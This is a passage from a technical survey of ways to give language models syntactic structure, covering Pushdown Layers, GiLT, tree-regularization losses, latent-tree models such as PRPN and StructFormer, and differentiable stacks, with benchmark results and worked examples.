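| the | shift | [The keys] to the | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| cabinet | reduce with *The keys* | [[The keys] [to [the cabinet]]] | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 |

In the last step, *cabinet* joins *the*, the result joins *to*, and the prepositional phrase joins *The keys*. The model has to choose this step before it processes the next word, and the choice would be wrong if the sentence continued with *in the office*. It therefore gives each choice a probability and follows several possible trees at once, as other syntactic language models do.

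The depths then affect attention. When the model is at position k, an attention head gives each earlier position j a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. A Pushdown Layer computes the score as

score(k, j) = (h_j + d_kj)ᵀ W_keyᵀ W_query h_k

where h_j and h_k are the hidden vectors at the two positions, and W_key and W_query are matrices the head has learned. Ordinary attention is the same formula without d_kj, the *depth embedding*, which is a vector the layer has learned for the current depth of word j. Multiplying out the brackets gives the ordinary score plus a term that depends on the word's depth but not on which word it is. The layer can thus learn to raise or lower the weight of all words at a given depth.

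Suppose the model is about to predict *are*, and the ordinary scores are 1.0 for *keys* and 1.5 for *cabinet*. *Cabinet* would get e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as much weight as *keys*. If the layer has learned to add 1 at depth 2 and subtract 1 at depth 3, the scores become 2.0 for *keys* and 0.5 for *cabinet*, and *keys* gets about 4.5 times as much weight. Unlike the mask in a Transformer Grammar, this adjustment does not hide any word completely, and the model learns during training how much depth matters.

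Murty and colleagues trained 16-layer models on the same 40 million words of news as Sartran and colleagues. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, Pushdown Layers raised the BLiMP score from 70.1 to 75.6 and the SG score from 69.5 to 82.3, about the same as a Transformer Grammar's 82.5. Perplexity improved slightly, from 20.1 to 19.9. On agreement sentences with a misleading noun, the model with Pushdown Layers put less attention on that noun than the ordinary Transformer did. It chose the right verb nearly 80% of the time, while the ordinary Transformer did so less than 60% of the time.

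On Wikipedia text, an ordinary model needed more than 40 million tokens to beat the SG score that a model with Pushdown Layers reached with 10 million. Murty and colleagues also trained models on artificial strings of brackets nested up to 10 deep and tested them on depths from 15 to 50. The ordinary Transformer chose the right closing bracket 40.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the model with Pushdown Layers. Since the ordinary model had also learned to predict the joins, the gain must have come from using the depths in attention.

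The main drawback is memory use. An ordinary layer computes one key vector for each token, but here the key also depends on the current position, so the layer needs one for every pair of positions. For 1,000 tokens and vectors of 1,000 numbers, the keys contain about a billion numbers instead of a million.

### From trees to dependency graphs

*GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to dependency graphs. A dependency tree gives every word exactly one head, but a graph can give a word several heads or none. This suits *semantic dependencies*, which show who does what. In *The dog wants to eat*, a semantic graph can link *dog* to both *wants* and *eat*, because the dog is the one that wants and would eat.

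For each new word, the model first predicts how many links the word has to earlier words, and then adds that number of its highest-scoring candidates. It records three features for every word so far:

- *Degree* counts the word's links. Each link to a word that depends on it counts 10, and each link to a word it depends on counts 1.
- *Distance* is the length of the shortest path from the current word. A step from a head to a dependent costs 10, and a step in the other direction costs 1.
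- *Depth* is the number of links to the root of the graph plus one, or 0 if there is no path to the root yet.

With an ordinary dependency tree, the record after *The keys to the cabinet* would be:

| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 20 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Distance from *cabinet* | 12 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Depth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last digit of the degree shows how many heads a word has. Only *keys* has a 0 there, because its head is the verb that comes next. The depths are all 0 because nothing connects to the root until the verb appears. The model turns the three numbers into a vector and adds it to the attention key, as a Pushdown Layer does with its depth embedding.

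Huang and colleagues trained all their models on the 40-million-word news corpus. They used three kinds of semantic graph, known as PSD (Prague Semantic Dependencies), DM and PAS, along with plain dependency trees, all from automatic parsers. They also wrote their own version of Pushdown Layers, so that every model without extra tokens shared the same base:

| Model | Perplexity | BLiMP | SG score |
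|---|---|---|---|
| Words only, 252M parameters | 14.8 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| Words only, 334M parameters | 14.7 | 75.4 | 71.8 |
| Pushdown Layers | 14.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| GiLT, plain dependency trees | 15.5 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| GiLT, PAS graphs | 15.0 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| GiLT, DM graphs | 14.9 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| GiLT, PSD graphs | 14.9 | 75.7 | 79.7 |
| Dependency Transformer Grammar | 14.9 | 76.1 | 81.2 |

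These SG scores are lower than those in Zhao and colleagues' comparison because Huang and colleagues left out one group of tests. For BLiMP, they used a tenth of the pairs in every row except the last, which uses the full set.

GiLT with PSD graphs gained 7.6 points on the SG suites, while its perplexity barely worsened. The larger words-only model has slightly more parameters than GiLT and gained nothing, so size does not explain the improvement. On BLiMP, the best GiLT models scored within one point of the baseline. Zhao and colleagues also found that building structure into attention helped much more on the SG suites than on BLiMP.

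Plain dependency trees brought almost no benefit. Huang and colleagues suggest that graphs with fewer links contain fewer parser errors and are easier to predict. PSD graphs average 17 links per sentence, compared with 24 for the trees. But PAS graphs have even more links than the trees and still did better, so the number of links cannot be the whole reason. Another suggestion is that GiLT, which allows any graph, cannot exploit the stricter shape of trees.

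Pushdown Layers gained only 2.5 points on the SG suites in Huang and colleagues' experiments, compared with 12.8 in Murty and colleagues' own. The two studies used different base models and averaged the tests differently, but this probably does not explain such a large gap. The size of the gain may depend heavily on the details of training. Huang and colleagues also give one score per model, and the scores of their own variants differ considerably. Removing the depth feature from GiLT lowered its SG score from 79.7 to 73.8 but raised its BLiMP score from 75.7 to 76.4.

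GiLT has a clearer advantage in speed. With one candidate structure at a time, it generated 43 tokens per second, compared with 53 for the words-only model and 24 for a Dependency Transformer Grammar, which writes its links into the sequence. With 100 candidates, GiLT generated 9.0 tokens per second and the Dependency Transformer Grammar generated 0.9. GiLT is still far slower than an ordinary model at accurately estimating the probability of a sentence, because it has to consider many graphs.

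### Adding structure to GPT-2

Because neither design changes the vocabulary, researchers can insert the new layers into an existing model. Huang and colleagues replaced the last 12 layers of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, and trained it further on the news corpus with its graphs. For comparison, they trained an unmodified GPT-2 on the same text:

| Model | BLiMP | SG score |
|---|---|---|
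| GPT-2 as released | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-2 after further training on news | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| GPT-2 with GiLT layers, after the same training | 83.2 | 85.5 |

GiLT's SG score was 6.1 points higher than the original GPT-2's, but 5.2 of those points came from the extra text and 0.9 from the graphs. On four text classification tasks, the version with graphs beat the one without by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Murty and colleagues had found similarly small effects when they added Pushdown Layers to the same GPT-2 model. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 72.9% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and fell from 54.8% to 54.5% on rating the sentiment of a sentence.

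### Trees that appear only in training

Pushdown Layers and GiLT must build a structure whenever they run. If trees are used only in the training loss, the finished model needs no parser and no search over trees. It also gives the probability of a sentence directly, so its perplexity can be computed exactly.

Du, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word and the syntax tree at the same time. They turned each tree into a list of *syntactic distances*, one for each gap between neighbouring words. The distance is the height of the smallest phrase that contains both words, where a single word has height 1:

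```
The  2  keys  4  to  3  the  2  cabinet  5  are  2  lost
```

Cutting the sentence at the largest number, 5, separates the subject from the verb phrase. Cutting the subject at its largest number, 4, separates *The keys* from *to the cabinet*. Repeating this on each remaining piece recovers the whole tree. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the extra loss penalises the network when it ranks two gaps the wrong way round.

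Du and colleagues used Shen and colleagues' LSTM with ranked memory cells, which already forms distances of its own while it predicts words. On about a million words of English news, adding human-annotated trees lowered perplexity from 56.2 to 55.7, while random trees raised it to 57.5. The benefit may be even smaller, because their own run without trees reached 55.9. In Chinese, where they trained on separate sentences, perplexity fell from 145.7 to 140.5.

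The gain depended on giving the network two sets of distances, one for predicting words and one for matching the human trees. With a single set for both, its perplexity was 55.9, no better than without trees. Even with two sets, the distances it used for predicting words matched the human trees less well than before. Du and colleagues conclude that the best structures for language modelling need not be the ones linguists annotate.

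Later work moved the idea to Transformers. Qian, Naseem and colleagues, in *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*, tested an additional loss for predicting structure alongside a model that writes out its trees. Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, instead trained one attention head to follow the tree. When the model predicts a word, the head should put most weight on the earlier words closest to it in the tree. The target weight for each earlier word is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the number of links between that word and the word to be predicted. For *are* after *The keys to the cabinet*, the targets in a dependency tree are:

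| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to *are* | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Target weight | 19% | 52% | 19% | 3% | 7% |

The extra loss measures how far the head's weights are from these targets. After training, the model runs like any other Transformer, and nothing forces the head to keep following trees.

Yoshida and colleagues trained models of the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 1.8 million sentences from the same news corpus. They compared several kinds of target, with two runs for each:

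| Target for the attention head | SG score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Transformer) | 71.7 |
| Random distances | 69.0 |
| Distances in word order | 70.1 |
| Constituency trees | 75.8 |
| Constituency trees, binary | 73.0 |
| Dependency trees | 77.1 |

Perplexity was about the same with dependency trees (47.7) as without them (47.5). The controls show that the improvement came from the trees, not just from training attention towards some target. Dependency trees probably worked best because the subject's main noun is closer to the verb than any other word in the subject is, whereas in a constituency tree, *The*, *keys* and *to* can all be equally far from *are*.

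A small amount of tree supervision worked best. The model did better with one trained head than with several, though any number was better than none. Doubling the weight of the tree loss worsened the SG score, and perplexity rose steadily with that weight. Yoshida and colleagues infer that a model needs to both predict words accurately and mirror the trees to learn syntax efficiently.

### Keeping phrases separate from their context

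Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, applied a tree-based loss to a Transformer's hidden vectors instead of its attention weights. In a model that computes along a tree, the vector for a phrase should depend little on the words around it. Their loss encourages the Transformer to represent the phrases in a sentence's parse tree this way.

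Let h_j be the vector at word j, taken from a few chosen attention heads in one layer. Because the model reads from left to right, h_j reflects all the words up to j. For a phrase running from word i to word j, the loss uses two angles, α between h_j and the vector just before the phrase, h_(i−1), and β between h_j and the vector just after it, h_(j+1). The phrase's independence score is

SCIN(i, j) = sin α + sin β

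which is highest when both angles are right angles. At the edges of a sentence, a missing neighbour contributes 0.

The model then has to prefer the correct way of splitting each phrase. In *he is very happy now*, the phrase *is very happy* could split into *is* and *very happy* (correct) or into *is very* and *happy*. The score of a split is the sum of the independence scores of its two parts, and the loss for the phrase is

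log(e^(score of split 1) + e^(score of split 2)) − score of the correct split

The loss is about 0.31 if the correct split scores 3.2 and the wrong one 2.2, and about 1.31 if the scores are swapped. Longer phrases have more possible splits, and the total loss is the sum of the losses for all the phrases in the tree.

Nandi and colleagues tested the method on the ambiguous tasks that McCoy and colleagues designed, training small Transformers for 500,000 steps from four random seeds. The tree loss raised average scores from 42.1% to 99.6% on questions and from 47.2% to 90.4% on tense. On questions, models with the tree loss settled after about 43,000 steps on average, compared with 460,000 for ordinary language models. Adding trees to the loss can thus give a network a fairly reliable preference for phrase rules without any tree-shaped components.

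On the 40 million words of news, the tree loss raised the SG score from 71.9 to 80.0 and the BLiMP score from 72.2 to 74.8. Perplexity rose slightly on test sentences from the same corpus, from 21.6 to 22.3, but fell from 49.1 to 44.6 on a different news collection. With random trees, the SG score was 71.8, so the SG gain depended on correct trees. But random trees still raised the BLiMP score by 1.2 points, nearly half the gain from correct trees.

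The model also needed less data with the tree loss. Trained this way on half the corpus, it scored 4.4 points higher on SG than an ordinary model trained on all of it. Parsing even 1% of the text brought some improvement, which matters because parsing a web-sized corpus would be slow and many web pages contain few proper sentences. Training took about 25% longer, not counting the time to parse the text.

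Using trees from a different source than the main training text was riskier. When the main text was Wikipedia and news appeared only in the tree loss, the SG score rose from 69.4 to 73.7, but perplexity on news also rose by 24%. Adding some ordinary news text to the training fixed this and increased the SG gain to 9.5 points.

Nandi and colleagues could also extract trees from the trained model by choosing the highest-scoring split at each step. On news text, these trees scored 95.2 out of 100 for agreement with the parser's trees. Agreement rose layer by layer up to layer 12, where they had applied the loss, and then fell almost to the level of random trees by layer 16. The model seems to build the structure first and then use it to predict the next word.

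As with GiLT, the benefit was smaller for a model that had already trained on a lot of text. Nandi and colleagues continued training Sheared Llama, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the news corpus. Its SG score rose from 80.7 to 83.9 without the tree loss and to 85.5 with it. They suggest that it is hard to change behavior a model has learned in large-scale training.

They then fine-tuned Sheared Llama to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which models often learn shortcuts. On a test designed to expose shortcuts, the original model scored 50.3%, about the level of guessing. Its accuracy fell to 1.9% after fine-tuning without the tree loss and to 43.5% after fine-tuning with it. The tree loss therefore prevented most of the drop, but the model still did worse than before fine-tuning.

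### Encouraging and suppressing syntactic attention

All these methods assume that attention to syntactic neighbours helps a model learn grammar. BERT develops attention heads that focus on syntactic neighbours without being given any trees. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it needs these heads to learn grammar. BERT sees the text on both sides of each missing word, so the results may not transfer fully to models that predict the next word.

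In ordinary training, the heads appeared abruptly, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The model's BLiMP score jumped shortly afterwards. To find out whether the heads caused the jump, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that measures the strongest attention between each pair of words linked in a dependency tree. Giving the term a positive weight penalises such attention and a negative weight rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

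| Syntactic attention | Word prediction loss | Text classification | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jump in BLiMP and made the model worse at everything else too. This is stronger evidence than finding syntactic attention heads in a finished model, because it shows that they matter while the model is learning. It does not prove that they matter because of syntax. Words linked in a dependency tree are often close together, so the suppression also discourages much useful attention between nearby words.

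Chen and colleagues encouraged syntactic attention by rewarding the strongest attention across all heads and layers for every link in the tree. This helped early in training but made the final model much worse at predicting words, and its BLiMP score was no better than the ordinary model's. Yoshida and colleagues may have avoided this by applying syntactic training to a single head and leaving the others free.

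Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved word prediction, and the heads then appeared sooner and more strongly. Chen and colleagues think that the model first learned other useful patterns that syntactic attention would have crowded out. Models did worst when suppression ended at around 6,000 steps, while they were switching to those other patterns. After much longer suppression, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never came. The advantage of brief suppression was no longer significant in longer training runs.

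## Can a model find useful structure without a parser?

Every method for guiding attention or adding a tree loss relies on trees from human annotators or from a parser trained on such trees. Shen and colleagues point out that few languages have enough annotated sentences to train a good parser, that people break the usual rules of grammar in places such as tweets, and that languages change. Children also learn to speak without seeing any trees.

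A *latent-structure model* has a component that can form a tree or a stack, but it trains on plain text that isn't labeled with correct trees. It learns only from the task, so training strengthens a way of grouping words if it makes the next word easier to predict. Training works by small adjustments, but a phrase either ends at a given word or does not. Most of these models therefore replace that yes-or-no decision with a weight between 0 and 1.

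### Learning where phrases end

An early neural example is the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN), which Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*, designed around the syntactic distances that Du and colleagues later took from human trees. In PRPN, a small network computes a distance for each gap between words from the last few words alone. The distances then limit attention. When the model reads a word, it looks back until it reaches an earlier word with a larger gap in front of it, and it can attend to nothing before that word. With the distances 2, 4, 3, 2, 5 and 2 for *The keys to the cabinet are lost*, the result is:

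| Word | Gap in front of it | Earlier words it can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| keys | 2 | The |
| to | 4 | The, keys |
| the | 3 | to |
| cabinet | 2 | the |
| are | 5 | The, keys, to, the, cabinet |
| lost | 2 | are |

To make this trainable, PRPN computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each earlier word i when it reads word t:

g(i, t) = α(i+1, t) · α(i+2, t) · … · α(t−1, t)

α(j, t) = ½ · (1 + clip(10 · (d_t − d_j)))

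Here d_t is the size of the gap in front of word t, and *clip* limits a number to the range from −1 to 1. If gap t is larger than gap j by 0.1 or more, α is 1 and the model can look past word j. If gap t is smaller by 0.1 or more, α is 0. When the gaps are nearly equal, the gate is partly open, and training can adjust the gap sizes to improve prediction. Before predicting the next word, the model has to estimate the size of the gap in front of it, because it has not seen that word yet.

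On about a million words of English news, PRPN reached a perplexity of 62.0, against 65.8 for Shen and colleagues' own LSTM. With ordinary attention in place of the learned distances it reached 64.4, so the distances accounted for more than half of the gain. But another group's carefully tuned LSTM had already reached 58.3. A version of PRPN that read single letters assigned its largest distances to the spaces, so it had learned to separate words.

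Cutting a sentence repeatedly at the largest gap gives a tree, as with Du and colleagues' distances. Researchers compare such trees with human ones using the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of the model's phrases that also appear in the human tree) and recall (the share of the human phrases that the model found). On sentences of up to ten words, PRPN scored 70.0, compared with 34.7 for random trees and 61.7 for trees that always branch to the right. The highest possible score was 88.1, because PRPN splits every phrase in two and human annotators often do not.

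Right-branching trees do well because English mostly puts the main word of a phrase first, as in *to the cabinet*. PRPN's cutting procedure also favours them. After each cut, it joins the first word of the right-hand piece to everything else in that piece, whatever the remaining distances are. Some of the 70.0 score therefore probably comes from the procedure rather than from what the network learned.

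### Ordered neurons

An ordinary LSTM computes separately for each memory cell how much to erase. The 2018 *ordered-neurons LSTM* ranks its memory cells and adds a *master forget gate*, which always erases the shortest-lived cells first.

The network first computes a probability for each possible dividing point between erased and kept cells. It then takes the running total of these probabilities, which gives the share of each cell to keep. With five cells and invented numbers:

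| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the kept part starts here | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of the cell to keep | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The running total can only rise, so the network cannot erase a long-lasting cell while keeping a shorter-lived one. The erased shares (0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 and 0) add up to 2, so the network erased about two cells here. A second master gate works in the opposite direction and sets how far up the ranking the network writes the new word.

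The amount of erasing at each word implies a tree. Suppose the network erases these numbers of cells as it reads our example:

```
The   keys   to   the   cabinet   are   lost
       1     3     2       1       4     1
```

Splitting the sentence where the network erases the most, first at *are* and then at *to*, gives the correct tree. For *are* to agree with *keys*, the network must have stored whether *keys* is singular or plural in cell 4 or 5, since it erases the first three cells at *to*.

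On the same news text as PRPN, the ordered-neurons LSTM reached a perplexity of 56.2, slightly better than the 57.3 of the tuned LSTM it was based on. Shen and colleagues also extracted trees from each of its three layers and compared them with human trees for sentences of all lengths:

| Source of the trees | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Always left-branching | 9.0 |
| Random | 18.4 |
| Balanced | 24.5 |
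| Best of four PRPN versions | 38.3 |
| Always right-branching | 39.8 |
| Ordered neurons, first layer | 20.0 |
| Ordered neurons, second layer | 47.7 |
| Ordered neurons, third layer | 36.6 |

Only the trees from the second layer beat the right-branching trees. Shen and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers are too close to the input and output words to learn more abstract structure. This is plausible, but identifying the best layer required human-annotated trees, so the method still depends partly on annotation.

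Better trees improved grammar only slightly. After training on 90 million words of Wikipedia, the ordered-neurons LSTM was right on 57% of agreement pairs with an object relative clause between subject and verb, compared with 52% for an ordinary LSTM. With a subject relative clause in between, it scored 66% and the ordinary LSTM 60%. The ordinary LSTM did better on most of the shorter dependencies, such as agreement inside an object relative clause, where it scored 88% to the other's 84%. In McCoy and colleagues' test, the ordered neurons also did not produce a preference for rules based on phrases.

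### Trees that change from run to run

A model might learn a grammar that helps it but doesn't resemble the one linguists use. If so, it should learn roughly the same grammar each time it is trained. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) tested this in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* with two models that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both models turn a sentence into a single vector by repeatedly joining neighbouring words and phrases.

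- *ST-Gumbel* computes a candidate vector for every pair of neighbours, gives each candidate a score, keeps the best one and starts again.
- *RL-SPINN* reads from left to right and decides at each step whether to take in another word or join the last two items. It learns these decisions by reinforcement learning, so a correct final answer makes the decisions that led to it more likely.

Williams and colleagues trained each model five times on nearly a million sentence pairs, with different random starting points and settings. They also trained similar networks on fixed trees. Accuracy on the more varied of their two test sets was:

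| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LSTM without trees | 69.1% |
| Trees from a parser | 68.2% |
| Balanced trees | 68.2% |
| Random trees | 68.0% |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3% |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5% |

ST-Gumbel did slightly better than the rest, but its trees matched human ones only about as often as chance would predict. They were also shallower than human trees and varied widely between runs. Williams and colleagues did find that the model treated negation fairly systematically and tended to group the first two words of a sentence together, and likewise the last two.

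The results with fixed trees suggest why, since a model gains little from discovering syntax if parser trees work no better than random ones. All the networks in the table first passed the words through a recurrent network, which could supply the context that a bad tree misses. Without that network, parser trees' advantage over random ones grew from 0.2 to 1.4 points, which is still small.

Models seem to learn better trees by predicting the next word than by classifying sentences. In Shen and colleagues' comparison on sentences of all lengths, the ordered-neurons LSTM, which was trained to predict the next word, scored 47.7. ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN, which were trained to classify sentences, scored 19.0 and 13.2, while random trees scored 18.4. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to trees learned by classifying sentences, but the instability also appears in language models.

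### StructFormer

In 2021, Yikang Shen, the first author of the papers on PRPN and ordered neurons, presented a Transformer version with colleagues. This model, *StructFormer*, learns by filling in missing words, as BERT does. A small network uses the word vectors to estimate how likely each word is to depend on each of the others, and these probabilities adjust the Transformer's attention weights. In its original tests on English news, StructFormer recovered 61.6% of the links in human dependency trees, ignoring direction, compared with roughly half for joining each word to its neighbour.

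Momen, Arps and Kallmeyer (2023), in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models*, entered StructFormer in the first BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child hears. They used the smaller of its two collections, which has 10 million words. They tried the tree-building network in two places, before the first attention layer and between the middle layers, where other researchers had found the most syntactic information. They also built both versions on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and varied the depth of the tree-building network:

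| Model | Perplexity | BLiMP and extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 32.8 | 66.5 |
| StructFormer, trees before the first layer | 26.5 | 67.9 |
| StructFormer, trees between the middle layers | 38.3 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa version, trees before the first layer | 21.2 | 66.7 |
| The same with a deeper tree-building network | 37.1 | 69.1 |
| RoBERTa version, trees between the middle layers | 23.2 | 67.7 |
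| The same with a deeper tree-building network | 22.5 | 64.5 |

(These perplexities come from hiding one word at a time and predicting it from both sides, so they are not comparable with those of next-word models.)

The first StructFormer had clearly better perplexity than the plain Transformer, but it averaged only 1.4 points higher on the grammar tests. It gained seven points on gaps in questions and relative clauses, and six on agreement. Its largest gain was 14 points on irregular forms, such as choosing *broke* over *broken*, which depends more on knowing the verb than on grouping words into phrases. The tree-building network also adds parameters, and Momen and colleagues warn that this may distort the comparison.

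The other rows suggest that much of the variation has little to do with syntax. A deeper tree-building network raised the grammar score in one position and lowered it in the other. The model with the best grammar score had the second-worst perplexity of the seven. Because the differences are so erratic, a gain of one or two points is weak evidence for latent trees.

### Composing phrases along learned trees

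StructFormer uses its guesses about structure to adjust attention and never computes a vector for a phrase. The *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer* (GPST), which Hu, Ji and others published in 2024, does compose phrases, using trees it finds itself. It trains two networks together:

1. The first network sees the whole sentence. It tries different ways of splitting it in two, splits the parts again, and computes phrase vectors along the way. It learns by predicting each word from the words on both sides, and the splits that help with this get higher scores.
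2. The best-scoring tree then serves as the training target for the second network, an ordinary left-to-right Transformer with a stack. At each step, this network either generates a word or joins the last two items on the stack.

This arrangement gives the tree-finding network evidence that a next-word model lacks. After *The child kicked*, it is unclear whether *kicked* is the main verb, but the tree-finding network also has the rest of the sentence, *found her way back home*, which shows that it is not. The second network learns to predict the joins, so it can then generate text on its own.

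Arps, Kallmeyer and Sajjad (2026), in *Minimal Pairs and Formal Language Models*, compared GPST with two other latent-structure models. One was StructFormer and the other was the Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network (UDGN), which uses an LSTM to guess a head for every word. They trained small versions of about 2 million parameters on 100 million brackets. The hardest of their artificial languages has round and square brackets plus an ambiguous bracket, written here as `*`, that can open or close either kind:

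```
( * ] )
```

The `*` has to open a square bracket, because if it closed the round one, `]` would have nothing to close. This resembles agreement with words that do not show their number, such as *sheep*, which can go with *is* or *are* just as `*` can pair with either kind of bracket.

Arps and colleagues tested the models on pairs of strings, one correctly nested and one not, and varied the distance between the altered brackets. All the models, including ordinary Transformers, got worse as the distance grew. Among the latent-structure models, those with better trees did better. GPST did best throughout, and its trees contained 67% of the true phrases. UDGN came second and often found correct links, while StructFormer found hardly any and did only slightly better than a Transformer.

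That pattern broke down on real text. The group trained the same three designs, at about 15 million parameters, on roughly 85 million words of English. They compared the trees with those of an automatic parser, scoring the dependency models by the percentage of correct heads and GPST by F1:

| Model | BLiMP | Agreement with the parser's trees |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 76.3 | none built |
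| StructFormer | 73.5 | 14% to 26% of heads |
| GPST | 72.4 | F1 of about 41 |
| UDGN | 69.8 | about 20% of heads |

The plain Transformer had the highest grammar score, and StructFormer beat GPST although StructFormer's trees were much further from the parser's. The two tree measures are not directly comparable, but the difference is large. Agreement with linguists' trees therefore did not predict grammar scores in English. UDGN chose the next word as a word's head about half the time, and fewer than 7% of the structures from UDGN and StructFormer were fully connected trees.

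GPST beat the Transformer on some parts of BLiMP, including subject-verb agreement (87.6 against 85.6) and quantifiers (69.0 against 64.2). It scored much lower on ellipsis (59.2 against 80.7), where a speaker leaves out words that the listener can recover. Each training step also took nearly three times as long.

None of the three designs consistently found the same trees when the group retrained it on the same English text with a different random seed. Within a run, the trees changed most in the first 20,000 steps and much less after 50,000, so a model settles early on one of many ways to divide up sentences, partly by accident. English may not give enough evidence to single out one tree for every sentence, or the training methods may be too weak to find it. Either way, these networks' trees are not a reliable guide to the grammar of a language that has no annotated sentences.

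### Stacks without trees

A model can also have a memory suited to nesting without producing a tree. DuSell and Cotterell tested Transformers, LSTMs and simple recurrent networks with a *differentiable stack*, which blends pushing and popping instead of choosing between them.

The simpler kind is the *superposition stack*, which Joulin and Mikolov introduced in 2015. At each word, the network produces a new vector and three weights that add up to 1, for pushing the vector, leaving the stack alone and popping the top item. It computes all three resulting stacks and averages them. Suppose the stack holds 0.9 with 0.1 below it, and the network wants to push 0.5 with weight 0.7, do nothing with weight 0.2 and pop with weight 0.1:

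| Position | After a push | Unchanged | After a pop | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The network then reads the top value, 0.54. A small change in any weight changes this value slightly, so training on prediction error alone can adjust how the network uses the stack.

This averaging is a drawback when a sentence has more than one possible analysis. After *She saw the man with*, the next phrase could attach to *the man* or to *saw*, but a superposition stack applies the same three weights to both analyses and blends the results. In a *nondeterministic stack*, the action can depend on the symbol at the top of the stack and on the state of a small machine that controls it, so the stack can push in one analysis while it pops in the other. It sums over all possible sequences of actions,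 weighted by plausibility, and produces a separate summary for each combination of state and top symbol. DuSell and Cotterell use three states and three symbols, which gives nine summaries. An algorithm that reuses partial sums makes this computation feasible.

In a Transformer, such a stack replaces the ordinary attention in one layer, and its readings become that layer's output. DuSell and Cotterell put a stack in the third of five layers, or one each in the second and fourth. These tasks require the model to repeat most of its input in a new form, which is hard with one stack because a stack returns items in reverse order. That order helps with matching brackets but not with copying a sentence. With two stack layers, the first could parse the input, the ordinary layer between them could copy it, and the second could handle the grammar of the output.

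DuSell and Cotterell used McCoy and colleagues' ambiguous questions and three similar tasks, and trained five copies of each model until it stopped improving. All the models had about 200,000 parameters and trained only on sentences without trees. Each was scored by the probability it gave to the complete correct answer, a stricter test than checking the first word. The recurrent networks failed even on ordinary test sentences, probably because their fixed-size memory could not hold a whole sentence for copying, so only the Transformers provide a useful comparison.

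On English questions, the Transformer with one nondeterministic stack gave the complete correct question a probability of 32% on average. Earlier studies had typically found 0%. The plain Transformer favoured the phrase rule when choosing the first word, but it rarely completed the question correctly, and its complete questions more often followed the first-auxiliary rule. A second nondeterministic stack further improved the choice of first word, enough to beat the long-trained Transformers of Ahuja and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues, though not those of Murty and colleagues.

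DuSell and Cotterell describe their networks as the first to generalise as people do from word sequences alone. That is true only if one excludes Transformers that learned the phrase rule through much longer training, also without seeing trees. The stack's advantage is that it produces part of the preference early in training. It may also help with ordinary text, since DuSell and Chiang found in 2024 that a Transformer with nondeterministic stacks predicted English news better than a plain one with more parameters.

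The other tasks gave mixed results. Every Transformer preferred the phrase rule both on German questions and when turning active sentences into passive ones. The nondeterministic stack chose the right first word for the German questions every time, and two superposition stacks did best on the passive task. But on the tense task, every Transformer preferred agreement with the most recent noun, although the nondeterministic stack came closest to the phrase rule.

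In *My zebra by the yaks swam*, a stack could store *zebra* while the model reads *by the yaks*, then retrieve it at the verb, but the ambiguous training sentences never require this.

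## Does training first on artificial structured data help?

How a network learns depends on its starting weights as well as its design. Those weights are normally random. In *pre-pretraining*, researchers first train an ordinary Transformer briefly to predict the next token of an artificial language, then train it on natural text as usual, starting from the resulting weights. The finished model runs exactly like a sequence-only model, with no parser, stack or special attention mask.

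Artificial strings share no words with English, so anything a model carries over from them must be a general way of processing sequences. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the idea of training first on other structured data to 2020, when Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that LSTMs predicted natural language better after training on music, computer code or brackets.

### Nested and crossing brackets

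Many of the artificial languages consist of brackets. In a *Dyck language*, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket and the pairs nest properly, like phrases inside phrases. In a *shuffled Dyck language*, every bracket still needs a partner but the pairs may cross:

```
Dyck, one type of bracket:   ((()))
Dyck, several types:         ([{}])
Shuffled Dyck:               ([{])}
```

In the last string, the square pair opens before the curly pair and closes while the curly pair is still open, so no tree can group them. Dependencies between words in natural languages mostly nest, but they sometimes cross. In Swiss German, for example, several nouns can come before their verbs, with the first noun going with the first verb, the second with the second, and so on.

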